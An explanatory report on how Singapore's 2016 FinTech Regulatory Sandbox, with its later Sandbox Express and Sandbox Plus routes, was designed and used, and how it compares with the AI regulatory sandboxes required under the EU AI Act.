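# Singapore's 2016 FinTech Regulatory Sandbox as a Model for AI Sandboxes

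## How the 2016 sandbox was designed

The FinTech Regulatory Sandbox, which dates from 2016, lets selected firms try new financial services on real customers under relaxed rules, within fixed limits. It is run by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Fintech, short for financial technology, includes payment apps, automated investment advice and online insurance broking. In the original route, called the bespoke sandbox, MAS sets the limits and the relaxed rules separately for each firm. MAS later added a fast route called Sandbox Express and a package called Sandbox Plus, which combines entry with a grant. Lawyers and policymakers now cite the scheme, usually alongside a slightly older British one, when they debate sandboxes for artificial intelligence, which the EU AI Act requires member states to provide.

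MAS has two roles that sometimes conflict. According to its entry in a compendium by GFIN, a network of financial regulators, it supervises Singapore's banks, insurers, capital market intermediaries, financial advisers and stock exchanges, and it also promotes the city as an international financial centre. The second role gives MAS a reason to care when a start-up takes its idea elsewhere.

Licensing gave start-ups a reason to leave. A company needs a licence or some other approval before it can broke insurance or run a market. In Britain, an unauthorised firm that provides financial services commits a criminal offence, as Ferguson (2016) noted in a presentation on the work of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Licensing keeps out firms that are broke, inexperienced or dishonest, but newcomers may have to bear large one-off costs and win authorisation before they can properly test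 demand for their product, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). In Singapore the wait could also be long, because MAS had to work out the risks of each novel product. Applicants often gave up or launched abroad, according to *Proposed Regulatory Sandbox for Fintech in Singapore Released* (2016), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The legal news site Conventus Law (2016) reported that June that MAS typically let an applicant operate only if it met every baseline criterion.

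### The British precedent

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a new product for a limited time under special terms and close supervision. *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 report by the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, based the model on clinical trials. It proposed that firms pilot products on real customers, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and detailed oversight. The Chancellor of the Exchequer accepted the recommendation in that month's Budget and assigned the work to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the British government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025).

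By November 2015 the FCA had a plan for a "safe space" where firms could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". A new firm could get a restricted authorisation for testing only. A licensed firm could ask for guidance on how the rules applied, a waiver of particular rules, or a letter promising that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test. The FCA opened the scheme to applications on 9 May 2016 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA’s regulatory sandbox opens to applications*, 2016). The scheme is usually credited as the world's first regulatory sandbox.

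MAS published its own proposal less than a month later, on 6 June, and took comments until 8 July. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *MAS Proposes a "Regulatory Sandbox" for FinTech Experiments* (2016) said that failure is often a feature of such experiments, and that the sandbox was there to "contain the consequences of failure" for customers, since nobody could prevent failure altogether. MAS invited firms to come forward without waiting for the final guidelines. It published these as the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) on 16 November, during the first Singapore FinTech Festival. By then MAS had received proposals that used distributed ledgers, big data analytics and machine learning, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Singapore FinTech* (2016).

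### The problem MAS set out to solve

MAS began the guidelines by noting that financial institutions could already launch new products without asking permission, provided they did their due diligence and broke no rules. Some were running small live trials with limits on transaction values or the type of customer. Neither required a sandbox. The problem arose when a firm could not tell whether a new service complied with the law. It might then "err on the side of caution" and drop the idea, which MAS considered a loss.

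The guidelines also describe a second difficulty, though MAS stated it less directly. Some start-ups know they cannot yet meet the rules because they are too small or too new. Relaxed rules help these firms most, while a firm that is unsure whether it meets the rules may need only a conversation with the regulator. *Regulating FinTech* (Lin, 2019), which drew on interviews with MAS officials, reported that MAS regards the sandbox as a last resort for cases where existing law leaves it unclear how to regulate a firm.

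### Getting in

Any interested firm may apply, licensed or not, at any time and without a fee. It has to satisfy MAS on seven points:

1. The service uses new or emerging technology, or uses existing technology in an innovative way. Research showing few or no comparable offerings in Singapore would help.
2. The service addresses a problem, or benefits consumers or the industry.
3. The firm intends to offer the service more widely in Singapore after the test, and is able to. If there are exceptional reasons why it cannot, it should be ready to contribute to Singapore in other ways, such as continuing development work there.
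4. The firm has clearly defined its test scenarios and expected outcomes, and will report progress to MAS on an agreed schedule.
5. It has defined boundary conditions, the limits that keep the test small enough to be safe and large enough to mean something.
6. It has assessed and mitigated the significant risks, for example by preliminary testing.
7. It has an exit and transition plan, both for closing the service down and for expanding it.

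MAS also said the sandbox may not suit a service similar to one already on sale in Singapore, unless the technology or its application differs. It may also not suit an applicant that has yet to test its service in a laboratory setting and learn which laws would apply to it.

Lin compared the sandbox's entry criteria with the British ones and found Singapore's less rule-based, with fewer prerequisites and more room for case-by-case judgement. Because the criteria were looser, many local entrepreneurs complained that they could not tell what would get them into the sandbox.

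MAS aims to tell an applicant within 21 working days of receiving all the information it needs whether the proposal is potentially suitable. This preliminary indication is meant to help the firm plan. The full evaluation that follows has no deadline; its length depends on how complete and complex the application is and which legal requirements are involved. During the evaluation, the firm may adjust its proposal after talking to MAS, for example by tightening the boundary conditions, and resubmit it. MAS gives its decision in writing, and a rejected firm may reapply once it is ready to meet the criteria.

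### Inside the test

The boundary conditions provide most of the protection. On the application form, a firm gives the test's start and end dates, the type of customer, a limit on the number of customers, and other measurable caps, such as a ceiling on transactions or on the cash it may hold. The firm must justify each limit and explain how it will avoid breaching it. It must also estimate the maximum loss the test could cause, including knock-on effects, and describe how it would reduce the harm to customers and the wider financial system. MAS can use this estimate to consider potential losses before the test begins, although it comes from a firm that wants to be admitted.

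A firm must tell customers that the service is operating in a sandbox, disclose the key risks, and obtain their acknowledgement that they have read and understood them. MAS publishes the firm's name and the start and expiry dates on its website. The FCA had considered informed consent modelled on clinical trials but had doubts about it as a general rule, because less sophisticated customers might not grasp that their rights were limited, and cautious people would opt out, which would skew the results. It preferred to agree safeguards with each firm individually. MAS required disclosure and acknowledgement in every case. It set no rule on compensation, but required a firm to meet or otherwise address its existing obligations to customers before leaving the sandbox.

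While the test runs, the firm reports on the agreed schedule and promptly notifies MAS of any breach of its limits. If it wants to change the service materially, it applies at least a month ahead and continues with the existing version while MAS considers the request. To extend the test, it applies at least a month before the end date and gives reasons, such as a flaw it needs to fix, customer feedback it wants to act on, or more time to comply with the full rules. MAS decides case by case, and its decision is final. The guidelines set no standard test length and no limit on the number of extensions.

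The regulatory relief ends when the sandbox period does. The firm can then offer its service more widely if it can comply fully with the law and both it and MAS are satisfied that the test achieved its intended outcomes. This kind of exit, normally with a licence, is known as graduation.

There are five grounds for discontinuing a sandbox:

- MAS is not satisfied that the test has achieved its purpose, measured against the scenarios, outcomes and schedule it agreed with the firm.
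- The firm cannot comply fully with the law at the end of the period.
- A flaw comes to light whose risks to customers or the financial system outweigh the benefits of the service, and the firm acknowledges that it cannot fix it in time.
- MAS terminates the test, for instance because the firm breached a condition.
- The firm decides to leave.

The wording on termination seems loose enough for MAS to end a sandbox when a firm won't admit an obvious flaw. The ground about flaws looks weak because it depends on the firm's admission, but MAS may also terminate for other reasons, and breach of a condition is only one example.

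### What MAS will relax and what it will not

Annex A of the guidelines contains two non-exhaustive lists of examples. The longer list covers requirements that MAS may relax. Most are financial: paid-up capital, liquid assets, cash balances, asset maintenance, fund solvency and capital adequacy, credit rating, general financial soundness, and licence fees. Others concern the firm's standing and the people who run it, namely board composition, management experience, relative size, reputation and track record. The list also includes MAS's own guidelines, such as those on outsourcing and technology risk management, which is a little surprising in a scheme for testing technology.

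A firm in the sandbox must still meet four requirements. It must keep customer information confidential, and its people must be fit and proper, particularly in honesty and integrity. It must also follow the rules on handling customers' money and assets, and the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

MAS did not explain why it divided the requirements this way, but the two lists fit the boundary conditions closely. Capital and experience make a firm less likely to fail and lose its customers' money. If the firm has only a few dozen customers and a cap on what each can put in, customers lose little when it fails, so MAS can worry less about how likely failure is. Caps do much less against theft, leaks of personal data or money laundering. Having few customers doesn't make it harder for a dishonest firm to steal from them, and the victims of laundering are mostly outside the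 test. MAS therefore admits firms that lack capital or experience but still excludes those it cannot trust.

The 2016 text does not name the statutory power that MAS uses to relax rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2019) describe the legal mechanism for the fast route. A firm receives either an exemption from the need for a licence or a licence with conditions attached, and the limits of the test become the conditions. MAS withdraws its approval by revoking the exemption or licence. The bespoke sandbox presumably uses the same instruments; GFIN's compendium lists "waivers or exemptions" among MAS's tools for innovators generally. The relief covers only requirements "prescribed by MAS", which suggests that a firm must still meet other agencies' requirements. The FCA had less freedom to relax rules because it could not waive any that derived from EU law.

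### The guidelines' own example

Annex C takes an imaginary firm through the old route and then the new one. The firm has built a service that fills a gap in the market, for an activity that MAS regulates or would probably regulate. It has tested the service rigorously in its own laboratory, but it is still unsure whether it has dealt with the significant risks because there is no precedent to guide the testing. It is also too young to comply with all the rules.

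Under the old approach, the firm applies for a licence and lists the exemptions it wants. MAS takes longer than usual because the product is new and the firm lacks a track record comparable to an established institution's. The firm may face an uncertain wait, abandon the idea, or take it to a country that looks more welcoming.

Under the sandbox approach, the firm emails an application and hears within 21 working days whether the proposal is potentially suitable. MAS checks the application against the criteria. The firm has recently raised $1 million, has doubled its staff in a year and has a plan to expand in Singapore. It proposes a six-month test with 50 customers to measure improvements in customer experience and check its estimates of risk. If the service has to close, the firm will warn those customers in advance.

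MAS could already grant firms exemptions before 2016. The sandbox added a way to approve a small version of a business for a short time without first deciding whether the whole business deserved a licence. The example ends at the assessment and doesn't include a figure for maximum loss, the rules MAS relaxed, or what happens to the firm in month seven.

### From the June draft to the November text

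The consultation drew 48 responses, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Here is the MAS Response to Feedback for the Fintech Sandbox Guidelines*, and MAS loosened the entry criteria. The June draft required a service to address a "significant" problem, but the November guidelines dropped the word "significant". The draft had also excluded firms that could experiment effectively in a laboratory and firms with no intention of deploying in Singapore. MAS dropped both exclusions after respondents called some of its proposed exclusions duplicative or inconsistent with the entry criteria. It also added the exception for firms that cannot sensibly launch in Singapore and included its outsourcing guidelines among the requirements it might relax, as Freshfields' *MAS finalised regulatory sandbox guidelines* noted. Start-ups got a simpler application form, which asks for a brief overview of the business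 plan instead of the detailed one required in the draft.

MAS also changed the rules on stopping a test. The draft would have ended a test if "critical flaws" were found that the firm could not reasonably resolve in time. In comments titled *Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016), the bank trade association BAFT asked what "critical" meant. MAS dropped the word and chose to weigh risks against benefits instead.

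MAS did not change its position on timing. Some respondents wanted the preliminary answer in 10 days, while others wanted a deadline for the final decision, a formal pre-application stage or automatic approval. Conventus Law (2016) gave MAS's reasons in its account of the November text: applications tended to arrive incomplete and need long clarification, firms could already approach MAS informally, and MAS wanted to understand every product before admitting it to the sandbox.

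The hardest question, which MAS itself put to respondents, was whether a firm should be allowed to expand if its test succeeds but it still cannot comply with the full rules, and whether that would be fair to competitors who do comply. BAFT said the firm should be allowed to expand if its product was valuable and posed no risk to citizens or the financial system. It suggested that MAS could issue a waiver or a no-action letter while lawmakers changed the rule, or keep the sandbox open until they had. There is a decent argument for this, because a test may show that a requirement is pointless for a certain kind of service, and the firm that showed this would otherwise have to obey the requirement or close. Lin describes the sandbox as a source of feedback that MAS can use to revise its policies, but the guidelines do not require MAS to reconsider a rule after a test.

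MAS kept its requirement that firms comply fully with regulations when they left the sandbox. Respondents had objected that a start-up's track record and management experience would hardly change during a test. MAS answered that applicants should know from the outset what they would have to meet and plan for it, and that a firm short of experienced managers should hire some before the test ended. Hiring addresses the lack of management experience but does less to give a firm a track record.

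## The sandbox in practice, 2017 to 2025

By November 2017 MAS had received more than 30 applications for its sandbox. Half turned out not to need it, and MAS told those firms to go ahead and launch. The other applicants were in the sandbox, had approval to enter it, or were still talking to MAS. Ong Ye Kung, a government minister, gave the figures at that year's Singapore FinTech Festival and called them "really encouraging", according to the news site OpenGov Asia. His view was reasonable, since a firm that learns it needs no relief from the rules has lost little except time. But the figures also suggest that many applicants wanted an answer about the law more than a supervised test.

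### PolicyPal and Kristal Advisors

In August 2017, PolicyPal became the first firm to graduate from the sandbox. Its customers photograph their insurance policies, and the app reads the text, checks for duplicate or insufficient cover, and sells new policies. PolicyPal could not meet MAS's licensing criteria, including those on track record and finances, and its text-recognition and analytics software was untested in the market. MAS gave it the exemptions it needed to try the service on a limited pool of real customers.

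PolicyPal, which closely resembles the imaginary firm in MAS's guidelines, left the sandbox as a registered insurance broker. MAS had excused the firm from its financial requirements, but by March 2018 PolicyPal had already raised US$20 million by selling digital tokens, as Lin noted. One firm's fundraising is not enough to conclude that the sandbox was the reason PolicyPal could raise this money.

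Kristal Advisors tested automated investment advice that was closer to what people now mean by AI. Its software used machine learning to study each investor's continuing decisions and adjust its recommendations, rather than recommending portfolios from a fixed set of rules. Ong said MAS had set boundaries for the test because the technology was untested and Kristal was an unconventional fund manager. The test ran from 10 August 2017 to 10 May 2018, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Did you know that next to PolicyPal there is one more Fintech*. finews.asia's *Digital Private Bank Hits Singapore* reported that Kristal could take only a limited amount of client money, but did not give the sum. Kristal's co-founder, Asheesh Chanda, expected the company to leave the sandbox after nine months and then decide which licence to seek.

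Kristal graduated from the sandbox. Lin counted it among the successful firms in 2019, and in October 2026 the wealthmanagement.sg directory entry *KRISTAL ADVISORS (SG) PTE. LTD* listed it as holding a capital markets services licence.

The two news sites reported two limits, a nine-month period and a ceiling on client money. Limits like these contain the damage from bad advice whatever its cause, so MAS had less need to understand the model in detail before the test began. They are much less useful for judging whether the advice is good. Nine months is a short time to judge an investment portfolio, because a rising market can make a poor one look good. A model that keeps learning is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a firm must apply a month before materially changing its service, because the model may change every day and somebody has to decide which changes are material.

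### Few firms used it

MAS officials told Lin in interviews in October 2018 that they had received more than 50 applications. Applicants had withdrawn about half, and another third had gone ahead without a sandbox. That leaves roughly eight or nine that MAS had approved or was still reviewing. By 26 July 2019, only two tests were running. Three firms, PolicyPal, Kristal and Thin Margin, had graduated, while others, such as TransferFriend, had left without obtaining the regulatory status they needed.

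These are small numbers for a city that had 756 fintech firms by October 2018. MAS officials were not troubled, because they preferred to write rules that firms could follow without a sandbox. Most of their contact with innovators happened outside it. The MAS fintech office had handled more than 3,000 enquiries since August 2015 from people including start-ups, banks, investors and journalists, and entrepreneurs told Lin that it answered quickly.

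Some founders had commercial reasons to stay out of the sandbox. Admission could look like a government endorsement, but it also revealed a firm's idea to competitors, and a public failure could put a young company out of business. MAS publishes each firm's name and test dates, which helps customers check whom they are dealing with, so it would be hard to remove this deterrent without weakening a safeguard.

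### Sandbox Express

MAS could reduce delay in the bespoke route, where its staff reviewed every application at length because they had to design separate limits for each firm. MAS's *Consultation Paper on Sandbox Express* (2018) proposed setting the limits in advance for a few activities whose risks were low or well understood. A firm would accept the standard terms or stay out. Lin saw the low number of tests as a motive for the change.

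Sandbox Express opened on 7 August 2019 for three activities: insurance broking, running an organised market, and remittance (sending money abroad for customers). MAS aims to give a decision within 21 days of receiving a complete application. In the bespoke route, a firm gets only a preliminary view within 21 working days. MAS had proposed tests of up to six months but settled on nine to allow for unexpected delays, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019).

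MAS assesses an Express application on two criteria. The firm's major shareholders, directors and chief executive must be fit and proper, and the service must be technologically innovative and bring some new benefit. If MAS finds an application too complex to assess this way, it moves the application to the bespoke route.

The 2018 proposal illustrates what preset terms look like:

| Activity | Proposed limits | Proposed relief |
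|---|---|---|
| Insurance broking | 1,000 completed transactions; no handling of customers' money | Exemption from registering as a broker |
| Running a market | No individual investors; trading of up to S$5 billion in securities or 5 million derivative contracts; no holding of customers' money or collateral | Exemption from recognition as a market operator |
| Remittance | S$100,000 in transfers outstanding at any time | A licence without the usual S$100,000 security deposit for each place of business |

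The protections differ a good deal. If a broker that never handles customers' money fails, customers do not lose their savings, and the insurer that issued their policies is still there. The S$5 billion figure in the market sandbox is large. MAS took it from limits it was already proposing for one tier of market operators, and the main protection is that individuals are excluded. Remittance money can disappear on the way, so MAS proposed to cap the amount in transit. MAS could choose such specific limits because it already knew how each business tends to go wrong. Doing this for Kristal's learning software would have been harder.

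MAS had planned to carry the remittance part of Express over to a new payments law. Instead, it closed Express to remittance firms on 7 January 2020, three weeks before the law took effect, which left two activities in the scheme.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore also put safeguards against misuse into the Express guidelines. A firm cannot have several applications open unless the proposals differ materially. If MAS rejects an application, the firm must wait three months before reapplying. MAS also rejects incomplete or unclear forms outright, so applicants must do more of the preparation themselves.

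Customers lose some protections when a firm gets the faster decision. Before signing up, they must acknowledge in writing that the service may stop and that they cannot use the industry's dispute resolution scheme. A firm that is exempt from licensing must also tell them that MAS does not supervise it. A licensed firm must tell them that MAS is unlikely to inspect its premises without sufficient cause. The firm reports to MAS every two months and declares each time that it has kept within the limits. MAS may ask questions or request a demonstration.

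Sandbox Express therefore offers relief from the rules with little of a sandbox's usual close supervision, and relies on the preset limits to keep losses down. A few weeks before it opened, the IMF's *Singapore Technical Note* (2019) had instead advised MAS to emphasise verifying, during the test, that firms complied with risk management and other minimum standards. The note considered that MAS had so far balanced innovation and safety well, but raised the concern that a failure in the sandbox could damage MAS's reputation. Regular declarations by the firm are a weak form of verification. MAS could reply that the activities in Express are low-risk by design, which is reasonable for insurance broking without client money but less obviously so for a market trading billions.

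At least one firm found the fast route useful. BondEvalue built an exchange where investors can buy small fractions of bonds and tested it in Sandbox Express with real clients and money. Its chief executive, Rahul Banerjee, said the predetermined terms gave the company "a clear path to licensing within a shorter time frame". This testimonial appears in EDB's *BondEvalue*, a profile by the Economic Development Board, the government agency that attracts business to Singapore.

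### Sandbox Plus

Sandbox Express made entry faster for a narrow group of firms but kept the novelty requirement. Until 2022, a firm could enter a sandbox only if MAS had seen no similar implementation in Singapore. This excluded the second company to bring a technology to market, even if it was just as unable to meet the licensing rules as the first. Testing also costs money at a stage when a start-up has few customers and faces tight limits on how many it can add.

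Sandbox Plus, which took effect on 1 January 2022, addressed both problems. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox With Sandbox Plus* (2021) announced that MAS would admit early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it. First movers would be able to apply for a sandbox and a grant in a single application, and eligible firms would join Deal Fridays, monthly events where start-ups meet investors.

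The grant covers 50% of funding, up to S$500,000. MAS pays it in three instalments, during and after the test, as the firm meets certain conditions. MAS said the money would help firms with cash flow and leave them better prepared for the market when they graduated.

The grant may also make it harder for MAS to shut a project down, or to refuse it a licence at the end, because MAS will have paid for half of it. Sandbox Plus combined MAS's roles as promoter and supervisor in one application form. The conflict between these roles could not have arisen in practice by October 2025, because MAS had not approved any Sandbox Plus applications.

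### The official count

That figure comes from MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* of 14 October 2025. He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, had asked how many firms had joined each kind of sandbox since 2016, how long applications took, how many firms later obtained licences and how many had closed. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, answered that MAS had accepted 19 firms. Fifteen had graduated and obtained licences, and one of those had since closed. The median time from application to outcome was about three months, including the time applicants spent answering MAS's questions.

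Sandbox Plus admitted no firms in almost four years. Gan explained that most applicants had proposed technologies and solutions that already existed in Singapore. This is odd, because MAS had created Sandbox Plus partly to widen the sandbox to firms that were not the first to use a technology. Most applicants may have wanted the grant, which was reserved for first movers, or applied too late to count as early adopters, but Gan did not say.

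Gan also gave a breakdown by kind of sandbox, but the table is missing from republished copies of his reply, including the one in the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2025). The rest of the reply does not show whether the 19 include firms admitted through Sandbox Express. If they do, the two routes together admitted about two firms a year. The three-month median is much longer than the 21 days MAS aims for in Express, so either few firms used the fast route or the median covers mainly bespoke applications.

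Several of the later graduates worked with digital assets, such as securities recorded on a blockchain. iSTOX, a securities platform now called ADDX, said graduation removed the limits on the size of the issues it could host and on its number of investors. Propine, which holds digital assets for clients, entered the sandbox in November 2019 and left with a licence in January 2021, according to IBS Intelligence's *Propine graduates from MAS’ FinTech Regulatory Sandbox*. Hydra X also graduated with a licence to provide custody, according to Fintech News Singapore.

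DigiFT, an exchange that uses software to make a market automatically, received two approvals in December 2023 after an 18-month process, according to CoinDesk's *Singapore's DigiFT Wins Regulatory Approvals From MAS After Graduating From Sandbox* (2023). Propine's 14 months and DigiFT's 18 are far longer than the six-month test in MAS's example. The licensing rules had few precedents for what these firms were doing, so a long test may have been sensible. But it requires a start-up to survive for more than a year under tight limits on its growth.

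The success rate of 79% (15 graduates out of 19) probably owes much to selection. MAS admits only firms that already have a plan for graduating. Firms with poor prospects are likely to have withdrawn earlier, as about half of all applicants had by October 2018. Some of the 15 might also have obtained a licence without a sandbox, though later or at greater expense.

A better test would follow the firms that applied and withdrew, whose identities MAS knows. If many of them gave up, moved abroad or launched a weaker product while similar firms in the sandbox prospered, that would be decent evidence that the sandbox helped. He Ting Ru had not asked about withdrawn firms, customers or rule changes. The text of Gan's reply has no figures on the withdrawn firms or on customers, such as how many people used the services being tested, how many complained or whether anyone lost money. He also did not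 name any rule that MAS had changed because of a test, although learning which rules to change is one of the main reasons for running a sandbox.

### The larger British scheme

Britain has admitted many more firms than Singapore. The FCA sandbox received 629 applications and accepted 172 by the end of 2023, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. The FCA took applications in seven cohorts until 2021 and has since accepted them all year.

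| Period | Applications received | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 |

The FCA accepted a third of the applications in the cohort years. In the year to March 2026 it accepted about a tenth, after the number of applications had nearly tripled. The later figures are less reliable, because the FCA's public list includes a firm only once it has begun testing, and some of the recent applications may still be awaiting a decision. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the FCA has become much stricter. The rows for 2023 and for the year to March 2024 overlap by nine months, so they can't be added together.

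The two regulators also admit firms on different grounds. Lin noted that Britain had admitted firms that arguably fell under no existing financial rules and so had no obvious need for a sandbox. MAS tells such firms to go ahead without one, so its total excludes them. Some of the gap between 172 and 19 therefore comes from what each regulator counts as a sandbox case. Acceptance rates are even harder to compare, because the text of Gan's reply gives no total for applications to MAS, and the "more than 50" that officials reported to Lin dates from 2018, before Sandbox Express and Sandbox Plus existed.

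## The EU AI Act's sandboxes and the argument over the financial model

EU lawmakers took the sandbox from financial regulation and put it into a law modelled on product safety rules. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as credit-scoring systems. These providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. The Act also requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes, where firms can develop and test AI systems under supervision before they sell them.

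### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal already included AI regulatory sandboxes. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, found that the proposal did not offer firms relaxed rules or testing in real-world conditions. Negotiators later added limited versions of both.

Under Article 57 of the final Act, a firm and the authority running the sandbox agree on a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, conditions and timetable. The authority advises the firm on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on how to meet the Act's requirements. It can suspend or end the test if it finds a significant risk that the firm cannot mitigate. Afterwards, it writes an exit report.

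The exit report has modest legal value. Market regulators and the independent bodies that certify some AI systems must take it "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent, but it does not create a presumption that the system complies with the Act. Ahern (2025) pointed out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that firms do get that presumption if they follow the EU's harmonised technical standards, although the standards were still unfinished at the time.

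Authorities cannot fine a participant that keeps to its plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Scholars disagree about how much this protection matters. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes noted that most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market or into service, which happens after the sandbox, so there may be little to fine. Ahern thinks the relevant duties do apply in the sandbox, and that the protection from fines confirms this. The first reading seems to fit the text better, because Article 2(8) excludes development and testing before launch from the Act, apart from real-world tests.

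The protection from fines could matter more under other laws. It also applies to those laws if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave advice. Data protection law, for example, applies as soon as a developer uses personal data, so a firm could easily break it in a sandbox. But Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes doubted that the AI Act can stop authorities from imposing fines under other laws.

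Participants remain liable for any harm they cause to third parties. Article 59 lets them reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in listed fields such as health, transport and energy. They must also show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work.

Articles 60 and 61 set separate rules for real-world testing. Providers may test a high-risk system on real people before completing a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. They can do so outside a sandbox if the market surveillance authority, which polices AI products on sale, approves the plan. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The authority may inspect without warning but has no duty to give guidance. High-risk systems tested on real people inside a sandbox must also follow these rules.

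### Where the sandboxes stand

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved member states' deadline for opening a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The law also postponed duties for high-risk systems, and the AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026.

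The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National supervisors still oversee some AI systems provided by financial institutions. Firms that want to include a real-world test in a sandbox can now cover both in a single plan.

The Commission still has to settle the detailed rules on entry, supervision and exit. It took comments on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. Under the draft, small firms would take part for free and authorities could charge larger ones. The Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, according to Marcelin's (2026) progress review for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The Omnibus has since required the rules to also cover the governance of sandboxes.

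Spain has the clearest example of a working sandbox. It received 44 applications, chose 12 high-risk systems and opened for testing in April 2025. That December, Spain's AI agency published compliance guidelines based on this early experience. In June 2025, Ahern found five other countries actively preparing sandboxes, four that had declared an intention to set one up and 16 with no detailed public plans. Marcelin was still relying on Ahern's survey in April 2026, so it is hard to say how many sandboxes have opened since.

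### What each scheme relaxes

| | MAS's bespoke sandbox | AI regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | One financial regulator | National authorities, joined by data protection and other regulators where their laws apply |
| Relief | MAS lifts some of its own requirements, case by case | Most duties stay in place, but authorities may not fine good-faith participants |
| Limits on the test | Dates, customer numbers and financial caps set for each firm | An agreed plan; six months for real-world tests of high-risk systems, extendable by six |
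| Consent | Customers acknowledge the risks | People give informed consent to real-world tests |
| Exit | Full compliance, normally with a licence, or closure | An exit report, followed by the usual conformity assessment |
| Liability | No set rule on compensation, but the firm must address its obligations to customers before leaving | The provider is liable to third parties under EU and national law |

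Most of these differences come from licensing. A financial start-up in Singapore often needs permission from MAS before it can operate, so MAS has requirements it can relax. Under the AI Act, most providers assess their own systems, sign a declaration of conformity and start selling. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes therefore compared the Act to data protection law, where regulators do little before a product is launched. When a test ends, MAS can refuse a licence, while an EU authority usually has no licence to refuse, although it can act later against a system that breaks the rules.

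The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. The Act's rules on real-world testing do give regulatory relief, since a provider can try a system on the public before showing that it complies. MAS keeps some requirements in place throughout a test, and many of its applicants needed only an answer about the law, which is roughly what the EU's sandboxes offer.

Ahern explained the EU's approach by arguing that relaxing rules makes sense while a regulator is still working out a new regime, but the AI Act is already written for AI, and firms mainly need help applying it. This argument is good for the Act's own duties but weaker for older laws that also apply in the sandbox, such as data protection law, which Ahern acknowledged was not designed with AI in mind.

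EU governments are more open to exemptions in other fields. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) called "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) that member states agreed on common principles in early December and that sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act.

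### A credit-scoring start-up in both schemes

Suppose a start-up has trained a model that uses people's bank transactions to predict whether they will repay a loan. In Singapore, it might not need the sandbox if it only sold scores to a licensed bank, which can launch lawful new products without asking MAS. It might need the sandbox if it wanted to lend through its own app, needed a MAS licence to do so, and lacked the required capital and track record.

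MAS could let the start-up run a nine-month test with 200 applicants and a limit of S$2,000 per loan, which would cap its total lending at S$400,000. Applicants would acknowledge the risks, and at the end the start-up would have to get a licence or stop.

These limits would contain the losses from bad loans, but such a small test would be poor at revealing unfair refusals. If 20 of the 200 applicants belonged to an ethnic minority, and the model rejected 40% of them and 30% of everyone else, the standard error of that ten-point gap would be about 11 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The start-up's risk assessment before entry could cover discrimination, but the test would add little evidence.

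In the EU, the same model would be a high-risk system. Spain's first sandbox group of 12 included a tool for credit ratings and solvency analysis, so the case is realistic. The sandbox authority would advise the start-up on checking for bias, documenting the model and planning human oversight. Much of this work could use past loan records, and several thousand would be enough to show a ten-point gap clearly. But the start-up would need a lawful basis for using the records, and a commercial lender probably could not rely on Article 59's exception for public-interest systems. Before scoring live applicants, the start-up would need their informed consent and an approved plan for real-world testing.

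After leaving the sandbox, the start-up would carry out its own conformity assessment and could then put the model on the market. The exit report would help if an authority later questioned the system. But the AI sandbox would not give the start-up a lending licence. If national law required one, the start-up would have to apply separately to the financial regulator, and might want a place in a financial sandbox as well.

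### Singapore's place in the European debate

Singapore plays a small part in European writing on AI sandboxes. Marcelin traces the idea to British fintech regulation in 2016 and mentions that Britain and Norway already had sandboxes for AI products. Ahern's history runs from Mark Walport's proposal and the FCA sandbox to the 19 EU countries that had fintech sandboxes in 2024. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes use the example of the Philippines, whose central bank let two telecoms companies pilot mobile money in 2004, 12 years before the FCA sandbox opened, and published rules on electronic money in 2009.

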